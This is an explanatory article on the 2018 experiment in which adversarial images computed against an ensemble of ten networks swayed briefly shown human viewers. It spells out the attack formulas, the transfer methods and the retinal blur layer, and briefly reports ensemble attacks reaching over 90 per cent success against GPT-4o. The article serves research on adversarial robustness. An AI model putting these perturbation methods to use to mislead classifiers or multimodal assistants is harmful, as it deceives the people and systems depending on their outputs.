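# The 2018 experiment showing that adversarial images made for neural networks sway people who see them briefly

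## What the experiment asked, and the background needed to follow it

An adversarial example is an input, usually a picture, that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning system get it wrong. The change can be too faint for a person to notice, yet a network that recognised a school bus in the original picture may label the altered one an ostrich. In 2018 seven researchers, most of them at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, tested whether pictures altered to mislead networks would also mislead people (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*).

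A participant sat in a dim room, 61 centimetres from a screen, with two fingers of the right hand on two buttons marked, say, "cat" and "dog". The participant looked at a small cross in the middle of the screen. After half a second to a second, a photograph replaced the cross for about 63 milliseconds, roughly a sixteenth of a second, followed by a rapid series of harsh random patterns. The participant then had a little over two seconds to press a button, whether or not they had made anything out, before the next cross appeared.

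People pressed "dog" more often when the photograph had been altered by computer to make neural networks classify it as a dog. The same happened when the choice was between spider and snake or between broccoli and cabbage, though the networks were much easier to sway than the people.

### How a picture can mislead a network

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label. A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255 in red, green and blue, so a picture 224 pixels on a side is a list of about 150,000 numbers. The classifiers in this experiment were convolutional neural networks, which pass this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored values called weights, adds up the products and sends the sums to the next layer. "Convolutional" means that a layer applies the same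 small group of weights to every patch of the picture. The last layer gives a probability for each label in a fixed set.

Training sets the network's weights automatically. A procedure feeds the network labelled photographs, measures the error in its output, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. The networks in the experiment were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories.

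To make an adversarial perturbation, an attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image's pixels instead. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first did this for deep networks, and named the phenomenon, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label they had chosen. They got AlexNet, a leading network at the time, to label randomly picked photographs "ostrich", using changes averaging about 0.65 per cent of the pixel range.

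Random noise has a much weaker effect. In the same work, noise so heavy that the handwritten digits were hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified. A computed change about one sixteenth as strong caused all of them to be misclassified.

Why should so little be enough? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that needs only one weighted sum, w·x, where x is the list of pixel values and w the list of weights. Add a change η to the pixels and the sum moves by w·η. Suppose no pixel may change by more than ε. The attacker then does best to change every pixel by exactly ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. With n pixel values and weights of average size m, the sum moves by

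ε × m × n.

The total change in the sum grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays tiny. With made-up values of 150,000 for n, 0.01 for the size of every weight and 0.007 for ε, the sum moves by about 10. If the attacker instead tossed a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel, the changes would mostly cancel and the sum would typically move by about 0.03.

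A deep network is a good deal more complicated than one sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves enough like one for the same trick to work. Their recipe is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the measure of error used in training, θ stands for the network's weights and y is the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists, for every pixel, how fast the error rises as that pixel gets brighter. The best-known example is a photograph of a panda that a network confidently labels a gibbon after its pixel values change by less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

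The recipe requires θ, which makes it hard to try on people. No one can read the strengths of the connections out of a living visual cortex and calculate the gradient from them, and a person's choice between two buttons doesn't reveal it either. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) illustrates this second problem in networks with a picture of an airplane. If a network outputs 99.9 per cent airplane and 0.1 per cent cat, a minute change to the pixels shifts those figures slightly, and the attacker learns which way to push. If the output is just the word "airplane", a minute change doesn't alter it, and the attacker learns nothing.

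### Transfer, and the signs that it might reach people

Transfer offers a way around the obstacle when the target is another network: a perturbation computed from one network often works on a second that was not used to compute it. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that perturbations made for one small digit-reading network caused a smaller one, with half as many units in each hidden layer, to misread 20.3 per cent of the altered digits. Stronger random noise caused it to misread none.

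Adversarial images also transfer between quite different kinds of program. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) altered handwritten digits to fool logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical classifiers. A decision tree, which works through a sequence of yes-or-no tests, then misclassified 87 per cent of them. This makes transfer to brains more plausible, but the same study also gives reason for doubt. The deep neural network was the most resistant method tested, misclassifying between 1 and 38 per cent of the digits altered to fool the others. If some programs can resist images made for other programs that well, a brain might resist them completely.

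In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) used five large ImageNet networks to test photographs, a harder problem than digits. Images made to fool one network could easily make a second give some wrong answer, but almost never the particular wrong answer the researchers had chosen. When they computed the perturbation against several networks together, a large share of the chosen labels carried over, some even to Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose network and training data they had never seen.

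Attacking several networks at once also worked better when the aim was to cause any error rather than a particular one. A perturbation made from a single network left another network right on 5 to 39 per cent of the pictures. When Liu and colleagues used four networks and tested on a fifth, it was right on 6 per cent at most, according to figures that Goodfellow (2018) reproduces in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. The chosen label matters most for a study of people, because a perturbation that only spoils a picture should make them err at random, whereas one that contains dog-like features should make them err towards dogs.

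A different kind of clue came from attempts to make perturbations more robust. Ordinary perturbations are fragile. In *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), a network labelled a perturbed picture of a cat "desktop computer", but labelled it "tabby cat" again when the picture was made only 1.002 times larger. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017) sets out the remedy, which is to optimise over many views of the picture at once. At every step the program draws random zooms, rotations, shifts and lighting changes, and looks for pixel changes that raise the average probability of the wrong label across all of them. The network labelled the resulting cat "desktop computer" in all of these views. Elsayed and colleagues thought the cat had also begun to look a bit like a computer.

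Brown, Mané and colleagues went further in the same direction in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), designing a printed sticker to work on any scene, at any position, against five networks. When they laid it on a table next to a banana, the network's classification changed from "banana" with 97 per cent confidence to "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence. In their tests, the patch was better at producing the "toaster" label than a real picture of a toaster pasted in at the same size. The patch itself looks like a garish toaster.

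A pattern that only has to work on one network from one angle can exploit any quirk of that network, but most such quirks are no use if the pattern has to work on many networks from many angles. It may then have to rely on the features that really distinguish toasters. In a talk on the experiment, Elsayed and colleagues hypothesized that perturbations that transfer strongly between networks target features that also matter to human vision, and so should transfer to people.

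The cat and the toaster were weak evidence, though. The resemblance was an impression, formed by people who already knew which label to look for, and Athalye and Sutskever described the change to one of their own robust cat images, made to be classified as "oil filter", as imperceptible. The toaster patch is a bright sticker that replaces part of the scene, not a slight change spread over a photograph. Somewhat stronger support came from neuroscience, where researchers had found that activity in the deeper layers of convolutional networks predicts activity recorded in the visual pathway of monkeys and other primates.

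Elsayed and colleagues write that researchers had widely assumed, "in the absence of experimental evidence", that adversarial images would not affect humans. The psychologists Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, call it an intuitive assumption that a person would not classify such an image as the machine does, and remark on how little work had tested it. They mention one earlier test, in which people shown altered handwritten digits still read them as the original digits. But people who have unlimited time to look at a legible digit will answer correctly even if the alteration influences them slightly. To detect a small influence, an experimenter needs a task in which people already make mistakes.

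The assumption that adversarial changes to an image don't affect people seemed reasonable. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that an observer often does not notice the modification. In a 2023 follow-up to the experiment, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, an overlapping team (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues) still began with the idea that a person might dismiss a perturbation as a harmless flaw in the image.

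### What counts as an adversarial example

Part of the difficulty was how to define "adversarial example". If the term means a picture that machines get wrong and people get right, no picture can be an adversarial example for people, and there is nothing to test. Elsayed and colleagues therefore used the definition from the OpenAI post, an input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake".

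First, a mistake means a departure from the right answer, whatever people happen to think. The paper's example is a program that decides whether numbers are prime, which should give the correct answer rather than the one a person in a hurry would give. Second, the change to the image need not be invisible. In this experiment it could hardly be, since a change that alters a person's answer has presumably altered what the person sees.

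Goodfellow, one of the seven, says he coined the term. He admits that it originally meant a small or imperceptible change and that no definition is generally accepted. He now applies it even to an unaltered photograph if someone chose it to cause an error. His example is his own snapshot of an apple in a mesh bag, which a good vision system tagged only as "material". The older usage continues in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which introduces the subject with pairs of pictures that look identical to the human eye.

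No mathematical test can settle what a photograph shows, so the researchers had to decide what counted as the right answer. They used the label that people had given the clean photograph and assumed that their changes were too small to turn a cat into a dog. The standard was therefore the judgement of people who had plenty of time to look. The experiment can show that hurried viewers depart from that judgement in a direction the researchers computed using neural networks.

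### Why the viewer had to be in a hurry

Signals from the eye pass through a series of visual areas in the brain, from early ones that respond to edges in small patches of the scene to later ones that respond to whole objects. Feedforward processing is the first pass of signals through this series. Recurrent processing uses sideways connections within an area or feedback from later areas to earlier ones, so a first impression of a dog might prompt a second look at the ears. The networks in the experiment were purely feedforward, with one pass from pixels to label. The visual cortex, as Elsayed and colleagues note, has many times more feedback connections than feedforward ones, and people also move their eyes around a scene. Vision scientists commonly believed that a brief glimpse leaves time for little beyond the first pass, and the experiment relied on this belief without recording brain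 activity to check it. If the belief is right, a person who gets only a glimpse should resemble a network more closely than a person who can study the picture.

The researchers attacked an ensemble of ten networks together so that the perturbations would transfer. They put a retinal layer in front of the networks to blur away detail the eye could not resolve, and they showed people each picture briefly before masking it. The short display also caused people to make some mistakes even on clean photographs, so that a small effect of the perturbations could show up as a change in their error rate.

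### What either answer would have meant

Elsayed and colleagues thought either answer would be useful. Before any machine could recognise objects, engineers believed that one could be built to do so, because brains can. Likewise, if brains resist adversarial perturbations, then a defence exists in how they work, and machine-learning researchers have good reason to look for it. If brains are fooled too, there seems to be less hope of building a network that never is, and the team suggests that security research should perhaps turn to systems that stay safe even when some of their components are misled. Neuroscientists would gain a tool, since a phenomenon discovered in networks could help to explain how the brain sees. Elsayed and colleagues also warned that someone might alter a politician's photograph so that voters find the face more or less trustworthy without knowing why.

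A yes was easier to establish than a no, because one set of perturbations that sways people is enough. If nobody had been swayed, the perturbations might have been at fault, since a brain could have weaknesses that nobody could find by studying feedforward networks. Elsayed and colleagues allow for this when they discuss viewers with unlimited time, who may be robust, or may be just as vulnerable to pictures that nobody yet knows how to compute.

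## Choosing the pictures and computing the perturbations

Every picture in the experiment began as a photograph from the ImageNet training set. An early version of Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues' paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018), lists the photographs by file name and gives the formulas for altering them. The researchers chose the categories, removed unsuitable photographs, and computed a perturbation for each remaining one against ten networks. They then discarded the altered images that did not mislead enough of those networks.

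### Six familiar categories

Many of ImageNet's 1,000 labels name a breed or species that most people could not identify, such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever". The team therefore combined labels into six coarse classes, in three pairs: dog and cat (the "pets" group), spider and snake ("hazard"), and broccoli and cabbage ("vegetables"). Each session used only one pair.

Merging the labels also meant that a perturbation no longer counted as a success if it only changed a network's answer from one dog breed to another. Changing "beagle" to "basset hound" is easy and is an error by ImageNet's standards, but it gives a person choosing between "dog" and "cat" no reason to press a different button.

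The six classes are very uneven in size. Veerabadran and colleagues count 120 labels for dog, while the cat photographs come from five labels and the spider photographs from six. Broccoli and cabbage are each a single ImageNet label. A perturbation towards dog can therefore succeed through any of 120 labels, but one towards broccoli can succeed through only one. The 2018 formulas don't correct for this difference. When Veerabadran and colleagues later paired dog with bottle, which has seven labels, they drew seven of the dog labels at random for each picture to keep the difference from influencing people's choices.

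Pairing categories that look alike probably helped. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) averaged the perturbations that many networks produce for one picture. They explain that a car can be turned into a snake in many ways, so each network's changes differ and averaging tends to cancel them out. Turning a hen into a cock takes much the same change in every network, such as a larger and redder crest. Cats and dogs are similar enough for this to apply, as are broccoli and cabbage, but spiders and snakes have much less in common.

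A reviewer at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published Elsayed and colleagues, suggested that people might have pressed the wrong button just because dogs and cats look alike at a glance. Resemblance surely does cause mistakes in a brief display, but it causes them on clean photographs too. The experiment compares the same pair of animals with and without the perturbation, so resemblance cannot explain a difference between the two. It does limit how far the result extends, since nobody in this experiment had to choose between things that look very different, such as a car and a snake.

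### Preparing the photographs

Elsayed and colleagues removed photographs with large green lawns or fields, along with others whose overall colour or brightness gave the category away. Among ImageNet's pet photographs, a large green background of this kind almost always means a dog. A participant could therefore learn to press "dog" on seeing green, without making out an animal, and a change of 32 brightness levels cannot remove a lawn. They removed only the obvious cases, so weaker cues may have remained. Because such cues point to the true category, they would work against the perturbation and could more easily hide an effect on people than create one.

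The team then squeezed the brightness values of every photograph, including the clean ones, from the full range of 0 to 255 into the range 40 to 215:

new value = 40 + (175 ÷ 255) × old value.

The researchers narrowed the range of pixel values because a screen cannot show anything brighter than 255 or darker than 0. Otherwise, a pixel at 250 that the perturbation should raise by 32 would stop at 255, and most of the change would be lost. The perturbation would largely vanish in bright skies and black fur. Narrowing the range left 40 spare levels at each end, which matches the largest change the researchers ever made.

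Squeezing the brightness left the photographs with about 69 per cent of their original contrast, which may have made the task a little harder for participants in every condition. Networks can also be sensitive to such a shift, so for the networks it trained itself, the team added to every training batch a second copy of the photographs with the brightness squeezed in the same way.

### How much each pixel could change

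Elsayed and colleagues set ε to 32 for pictures perturbed towards the other answer, and to 40 in the false condition, where the photograph shows neither answer. They wanted a change that people could notice on the screen but that was still small compared with the full range of pixel values. Both limits are large by the standards of machine learning, where 8 is common. Even 32 levels are 18 per cent of the 175 that remained for the photograph after its range was compressed.

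The limit, ε, applies to the largest change at any pixel. If every change in a finished perturbation was smaller than ε, the researchers scaled up the whole pattern until its largest change reached ε. Two perturbations with the same ε can still differ considerably in overall strength, since one may reach the limit at a few pixels and the other across most of the picture.

The researchers' standard for a mistaken answer depends on a cat still being a cat after a perturbation within the limit of 32. One of their own pictures is a counterexample, or close to it. The early version of the paper opens with a cat they perturbed towards dog, and it looks like a dog however long one studies it. A careful viewer can still find the cat's long white whiskers and the original outline of its head against the wall. Elsayed and colleagues ask whether the picture now objectively shows a dog, or a cat that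 fools people, and they leave the question open.

Later work gives more reason to doubt that keeping pixel changes small preserves the category people see in a picture. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture demonstration with perturbations of at most 8 levels, computed against a classifier that processes a picture at several resolutions and combines the results. Most viewers took a perturbed picture of a house for a road, and one of the sea for a mountain. The demonstration used selected examples and did not measure how often such perturbations fail to mislead people.

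Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo studied how perturbations affect people more systematically in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). They used adversarially trained networks, which learn from perturbed pictures and so become harder to mislead. They limited the total size of the perturbation, measured over all pixels, to a level at which random changes don't affect people's answers. Within that limit, they found computed perturbations that strongly changed the category people reported.

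The best check on the 2018 pictures came five years later, when Veerabadran and colleagues gave people unlimited time to choose between cat and dog. Participants still named the original animal on about 86 per cent of trials with perturbed pictures, so an ε of 32 seems to have left most of the animals recognisable.

### One probability for a whole category

To push a picture towards "dog", the attacker needs a single number that says how strongly a network favours dogs of any breed. A network's last layer first computes a score for each of the 1,000 labels, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. Raising e to the power of each score makes them all positive, and dividing by their total turns them into probabilities. Elsayed and colleagues write F̃ₖ(i|X) for the positive number that network k gives to label i on picture X, before the division. The probability of the target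 category is then

Pₖ(target | X) = σ( log [ Σ F̃ₖ(i|X) over labels in the target ÷ Σ F̃ₖ(i|X) over all other labels ] ).

The fraction in the square brackets is the odds of the target, and its logarithm is the coarse-class logit. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a logit back into a probability.

Suppose a network gives 0.30 to beagle, 0.20 to poodle, 0.10 to all other dogs together and 0.40 to everything that isn't a dog. The odds of dog are 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5, and the logit is the logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. Applying σ to 0.41 gives 0.60, the sum of the dog probabilities. The logit is useful because it is better to average across networks than the probability, as the next step shows.

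The other labels in the formula are all the labels outside the target category, not only those of its partner. A perturbation that pushes a cat towards dog therefore has to make dog score higher than "sofa" and "washing machine" as well as "tabby". This is a harder test than the participants faced, since they had only two buttons to choose from.

### Combining the networks

With ten networks there are ten such probabilities, and the attack needs one. Elsayed and colleagues combined them as

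P_ens(y|X) ∝ exp( Eₖ[ log Fₖ(y|X) ] ),

and took as the quantity to reduce

J(X | y_target) = −log P_ens(y_target | X).

y is a category, y_target is the category the attacker wants, and Fₖ(y|X) is the probability that network k assigns to y, calculated as above. Eₖ is the average over the networks. The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling so that the probabilities of "target" and "not target" add up to 1. The loss, J, is near zero when the ensemble gives the target a probability close to 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

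Averaging the logarithms and then undoing the logarithm gives a geometric mean. With only two outcomes, target or not, the rescaled geometric mean equals σ applied to the average of the networks' logits.

This can give a different result from an ordinary average. Suppose three networks assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 to the target. Their ordinary average is 0.60, which would suggest that the attack is succeeding. The corresponding logits are about 2.2, 2.2 and −4.6, which average −0.07, and σ converts that to 0.48. The one very low probability pulls the ensemble below one half, even though the other two networks strongly favour the target.

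The difference mainly affects which networks' outputs the attack changes. If a change to the picture raises a network's logit by a small amount, its probability p rises by about p × (1 − p) times that amount. The factor is 0.09 for a network at 0.9 and about 0.01 for the network at 0.01. An attack on the ordinary average of the probabilities would gain about nine times as much from raising the logit of the first network, which already gives the wanted answer, and would tend to have little effect on the second. With averaged logits, the same small rise counts equally in every network.

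A high ensemble score doesn't mean that every network assigns the picture to the target class. If two of three networks give that class a probability of 0.99 and the third gives it 0.01, averaging their logits yields an ensemble probability of 0.82. So the researchers also had to check each network separately.

Veerabadran and colleagues later did the same steps in a different order, averaging the networks' logits for each fine label before merging the labels. The order could matter for dogs, because under the 2018 formula, if one network classifies a picture as a beagle and another as a poodle, both count fully as dog. In the later formula, a picture scores higher if the networks classify it as the same breed, which might favour perturbations that look like a particular breed. Neither team compared the two formulas.

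### The search for pixel changes

What remains is to find pixel changes that make J small. The team used the iterative attack of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, which repeats the signed-gradient recipe many times in small steps:

X̃ₙ = Xₙ₋₁ − α · sign( ∇J(Xₙ₋₁ | y_target) )

Xₙ = clip( X̃ₙ, [X − ε, X + ε] ).

X is the clean photograph, Xₙ is the picture after n steps, and the search starts from X₀ = X. As before, ∇J is the gradient, and "sign" keeps only its direction for each pixel value. The step size α was 2, so each step moves every pixel value by two levels in the direction that lowers the loss. The formula has a minus sign because the attacker wants to reduce the loss for a chosen wrong answer, whereas the single-step method had a plus sign to increase the error on the right one.

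The second line keeps each pixel value within ε of its value in the clean photograph. If ε is 32, a value that starts at 120 may end anywhere from 88 to 152, and "clip" sets any value outside that range to the nearer end. At two levels a step, a value needs 16 steps in the same direction to reach the limit. Many values will not move straight there, because the gradient changes as the picture changes, and a later step may darken a pixel that earlier steps brightened.

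The gradient is reliable only for small changes to the current picture. Changing every pixel by 32 levels in one step would be quicker, but the gradient may not give the right direction for the ten networks together over that large a change.

In the 2018 experiment, participants sat at a fixed distance from the screen, so the team could compute each perturbation for one view. In later experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, participants worked on their own computers, so the researchers used Athalye and Sutskever's method of random views. They rotated the picture by up to 30 degrees, shrank it to as little as half its size and shifted it by up to a quarter of its width.

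### The ten networks and the filter

The ensemble's ten networks used six designs from two related families. ResNets, whose names end in their number of layers, let signals skip past layers. Inception networks apply filters of several sizes side by side, and Inception ResNet V2 combines the two ideas. Five of the ten networks were available for anyone to download, and the researchers trained the other five themselves with the retinal layer in place. The table gives Elsayed and colleagues' figures for the percentage of new ImageNet photographs that each network labelled correctly, choosing among all 1,000 labels. The last column shows two more networks, which the researchers kept out of the ensemble for testing.

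| Design | Public copy | Copy trained with the retinal layer | Kept for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet V2 50 | – | 70.8 | 75.6 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 77.0 | 72.1 | – |
| ResNet V2 152 | 77.8 | – | – |
| Inception V3 | 78.0 | 74.5 | 77.6 |
| Inception V4 | 80.2 | 75.2 | – |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 80.4 | 76.6 | – |

The experiment used a photograph only if all ten networks put the clean version in the right coarse class and gave the target answer for the perturbed version. In the false condition, only seven of the ten had to give the target answer for the perturbed version, presumably because it is harder to make an airplane pass for a dog than a cat.

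The ensemble's accuracy was 100 per cent on clean pictures and zero on perturbed ones because the researchers had discarded every picture that would have changed those figures. The figures are therefore not evidence of how well the ensemble or the attack performs in general. Participants also saw only the photographs on which this attack works best, so the effect on people might well be smaller for photographs in general.

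In the false condition, the filter could bias the results by passing only one version of a photograph. With a photograph of a fox, for example, the networks may be easy to push towards "dog" and hard to push towards "cat", so that only the dog version passes. People may then press "dog" because a fox looks like a dog, and their answers would count as an effect of the perturbation. Using both versions of each photograph removes the problem, because the fox's resemblance to a dog would then count once for the perturbation and once against it. The examples in the slides of Elsayed and colleagues come in such pairs.

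### Testing the pictures on two further networks

Before testing people, the team tried the perturbations on two networks that had not been used to compute them. One was an ordinary ResNet V2 50. The other was an Inception V3 with adversarial training, which should have made it harder to mislead. Both put between 96 and 100 per cent of the clean pictures in the right category, and neither gave the target answer for any of them.

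| Answers to perturbed pictures (%) | Pets | Hazard | Vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet V2 50: target category | 87 | 85 | 57 |
| ResNet V2 50: original category | 8.7 | 9.4 | 13 |
| Inception V3, adversarially trained: target category | 89 | 87 | 74 |
| Inception V3, adversarially trained: original category | 6.0 | 6.9 | 17 |

When the researchers turned the same perturbations upside down, the two networks gave the target answer on at most 1.5 per cent of pictures, so the effect depends on how the perturbation lines up with the photograph. Adversarial training gave no protection here, as the network trained that way gave the target answer slightly more often than the other.

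The perturbations worked least well on the vegetables. With ResNet V2 50, the target and the original category together account for only 70 per cent of the answers, so the network must have given some other answer for the remaining 30 per cent, which participants couldn't do because they had only two buttons. The number of labels may explain the network's other answers. A perturbation that drives a network away from "cabbage" can easily lead it to a similar vegetable such as cauliflower, which has its own ImageNet label, whereas one that drives it away from the cats can lead it to any of 120 dog breeds. Resemblance between the two categories can't be the explanation, since broccoli and cabbage look more alike than spiders and snakes do.

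The two networks used in this test had their own weights, but the ensemble already contained another ResNet V2 50 and two other copies of Inception V3. All of these networks had learned from ImageNet, whose training set supplied the pictures in the experiment. The test therefore shows that the perturbations carry over to networks closely similar to the ones that produced them, a group that doesn't include the brain.

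Attacks do seem to transfer less well to networks that differ more from those in the ensemble. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, a larger study by a different team from the 2016 one, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) attacked ensembles drawn from 64 networks and tested the results on designs from outside the ensemble, with ε at 8. In one comparison, with cars and ships as the targets, the better of two attack methods succeeded on 77 to 79 per cent of pictures against ResNeXt50, which is closely related to the ResNets in the ensemble. It succeeded on 58 to 65 per cent against two newer designs, Swin-v2 and ConvNeXt. The figures of 85 to 89 per cent for closely related networks therefore probably overstate how well the 2018 perturbations would have done against an unfamiliar one.

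### Whether people needed the ensemble

There is good evidence that attacking several networks at once improves transfer to other networks, but the 2018 evidence that it improves transfer to people comes from one cat picture. Elsayed and colleagues perturbed the picture towards dog several times, using more networks each time. Both test networks still classified the version made with one network as a cat. One of them classified the version made with five as a dog, and both did so for the version made with ten. The researchers thought the cat also looked more and more like a dog to a human eye. In another series they kept all ten networks and raised ε from 8 to 40 in steps of 8, and they found the cat somewhat dog-like even at 8.

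None of this was part of the experiment. The participants saw only perturbations that the team had computed against all ten networks, with ε at 32 or 40. The impression that the cat looks more like a dog comes from a single picture, and again from viewers who knew what to look for. Elsayed and colleagues also caution that a cat that looks more like a dog may be closer to fooling people, or may just be closer to being a picture of a dog. They left the question of whether the ensemble had been necessary for later work.

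Menn and colleagues came closest to testing this with people. They took 200 photographs from 20 categories and computed perturbations for each using 270 networks, with ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network. They then averaged the 2,700 results for each photograph. They reasoned that each network's perturbation contains a few meaningful features and a lot of noise specific to that network. Averaging across 270 networks reduces independent noise by a factor of about 16 while preserving the features the networks share.

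Participants could usually identify the category of the original photograph from the averaged perturbation alone. They saw the perturbation with its contrast increased and chose from a list of 20 categories. They were right 80.7 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 5 per cent. The perturbation for a photograph of a shark, for example, showed the shark's outline with light and dark reversed, to weaken the outline in the photograph.

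This does not fully answer the question, for two reasons. Menn and colleagues never showed people the perturbations from a single network. Only a network, VGG-16, judged those, and it scored no better than guessing, compared with 38 to 56 per cent for the averaged perturbations. They also used attacks that aim for any wrong answer, so people recognised the thing the perturbation was erasing, whereas the 2018 experiment needed perturbations that add features of a chosen category. Menn and colleagues found such features subtler. Their examples are a Siamese cat that gains orange fur and stripes as it is changed into a tiger, and the hen that becomes a cock.

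The 2024 study by Liu and colleagues gives the clearest picture of what ensemble size does to machines. With T networks in the ensemble, the share of pictures for which an unfamiliar network gives the chosen answer follows

success rate = a · log T + C,

where a and C are constants that depend on the network under attack and the target. Every doubling of the ensemble adds the same number of percentage points, and this held up to 64 networks. Going from one network to the ten of 2018 is a little over three doublings. By attacking a group of image encoders instead of classifiers, the team also got more than 90 per cent success against GPT-4o, a commercial language model that accepts pictures.

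Ordinary networks' gradients point in nearly random directions, so the more of them are averaged, the more they cancel, until the average no longer guides the search. This may have affected Elsayed and colleagues only slightly, since they used ten networks, but Liu and colleagues used larger ensembles and needed a method that favours directions on which the gradients agree. They argue that the resulting perturbations look more meaningful as the ensemble grows, but they judged this by inspecting the images themselves and did not test it with human viewers.

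Smaller ensembles can also sway people. Veerabadran and colleagues used six networks for most of their later experiments and only two in one variant, and people's choices still leaned the way the networks predicted. With two networks, the lean was 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points above chance, compared with roughly 6 in the corresponding experiment with six. The difference can't be attributed to the number of networks, because the pairs were also newer designs trained on far more photographs.

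One network may even be enough if it is adversarially trained. In *L-WISE* (2024), researchers used a single such network to change photographs in ways that raised its score for the correct label, and people then recognised the photographs more easily. Menn and colleagues suggest why this could work. Noise in a network's gradient makes the network easier to mislead without improving its accuracy, so adversarial training tends to remove it, much as averaging over many networks does. On this view, using ten networks in 2018 was one way to get at the features beneath the noise, and adversarial training would have been another.

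Adversarially trained networks still have peculiarities of their own. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two such networks confidently disagree, with one answering "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two answers with no time limit. The four networks in the study matched people's choices about equally often, from 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time. The average had to be near 50 because every choice matched one network's answer and not the other's. But the people largely agreed among themselves, and the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86 per cent of the time.

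The same pictures were a fairer test of 17 other adversarially trained networks, which had not been used to make them. These networks matched people's choices 67.3 per cent of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Reznik and colleagues point out that perturbations can transfer to people even when networks and people share only some of the features they use.

None of these studies showed people the same photographs, at the same ε, with perturbations from one, five and ten networks of the same kind. They do give a reason to expect that more networks would help, because a perturbation that has to work on ten networks can't depend on the quirks of one. The gain is probably limited, because networks that learned from the same photographs may share quirks that people lack, and adding more networks of the same kind would not filter those out.

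## Blurring the networks' input to match the eye

All ten networks in the ensemble process every part of a picture at the same resolution. The human eye has high resolution only in the fovea, which covers roughly the central 5 degrees of the visual field, and resolution falls steadily further out. Adding more such networks to the ensemble would not remove this difference.

A perturbation computed from such networks may therefore include changes that people can't see. Suppose the pixels near a corner alternate between slightly lighter and slightly darker. A network can respond to that pattern, but a person looking at the centre sees only the average. Elsayed and colleagues reasoned that such a fine pattern would not affect perception because the eye could not detect it. It would also leave less room for a visible pattern, since each pixel may change by only 32 levels.

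Elsayed and colleagues used a retinal layer, which blurs the picture increasingly towards its edges before the network receives it. In their talk on the experiment, they listed this layer as their way of making the networks' initial visual processing more like the brain's.

### From viewing distance to a cut-off frequency

The blur at each point depends on its eccentricity, the angle between that point and the centre of gaze. Participants looked at a cross in the middle of the screen, so the researchers took the centre of the picture as the centre of gaze. For a point at distance |c| from there, on a screen at distance d from the viewer, the eccentricity is

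θ = arctan( |c| ÷ d ).

The pictures were 15.24 centimetres square and the screen was 61 centimetres away. The middle of an edge is 7.62 centimetres from the centre, an eccentricity of about 7.1 degrees, and a corner is 10.8 centimetres away, or about 10 degrees. The central 5 degrees form a circle 5.3 centimetres across, which covers less than a tenth of the picture's area.

The next quantity is the smallest gap, as an angle, at which the eye can still tell two points apart:

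r_rad = min( αθ, β ).

Here α sets how quickly the gap widens with eccentricity, and β is a limit. The researchers based the fall-off on measurements of the macaque visual system that Van Essen and Anderson published in 1995.

The minimum in this formula is puzzling because it makes β an upper limit on the blur and leaves the exact centre unblurred. One would expect a maximum, with β as a lower limit, since even the fovea can't resolve infinitely fine detail. If β stood for the fovea's resolution limit and the program really took the minimum, the layer would have blurred almost nothing. But a lower limit would hardly have mattered at the centre of these pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues report that the pictures were 256 pixels on a side, so each pixel spanned about 3.4 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), while a person with normal sight can resolve about one arcminute.

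The program then converts the angle into a distance on the screen. A point at eccentricity θ lies d × tan θ from the centre, and the rate at which this distance grows with θ gives

r_m = d × r_rad × (1 + tan²θ).

The last factor corrects for the flatness of the screen and adds only 3 per cent even at the corners. Elsayed and colleagues' printed formula leaves out d. Since d is 0.61 metres, leaving it out would make every gap about 1.6 times too wide, unless they chose α to compensate.

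With d restored, r_m barely depends on the viewing distance. When a viewer leans closer, a detail near the edge takes up a larger angle, but it also lies more degrees from the centre of gaze, where the eye resolves less. For pictures of this size the two effects nearly cancel, and r_m is close to α times the distance from the picture's centre. So, as long as the limit β doesn't come into effect, participants didn't need to stay at exactly 61 centimetres. Whether they kept looking at the cross matters much more, and the researchers describe no eye tracker that could have checked this.

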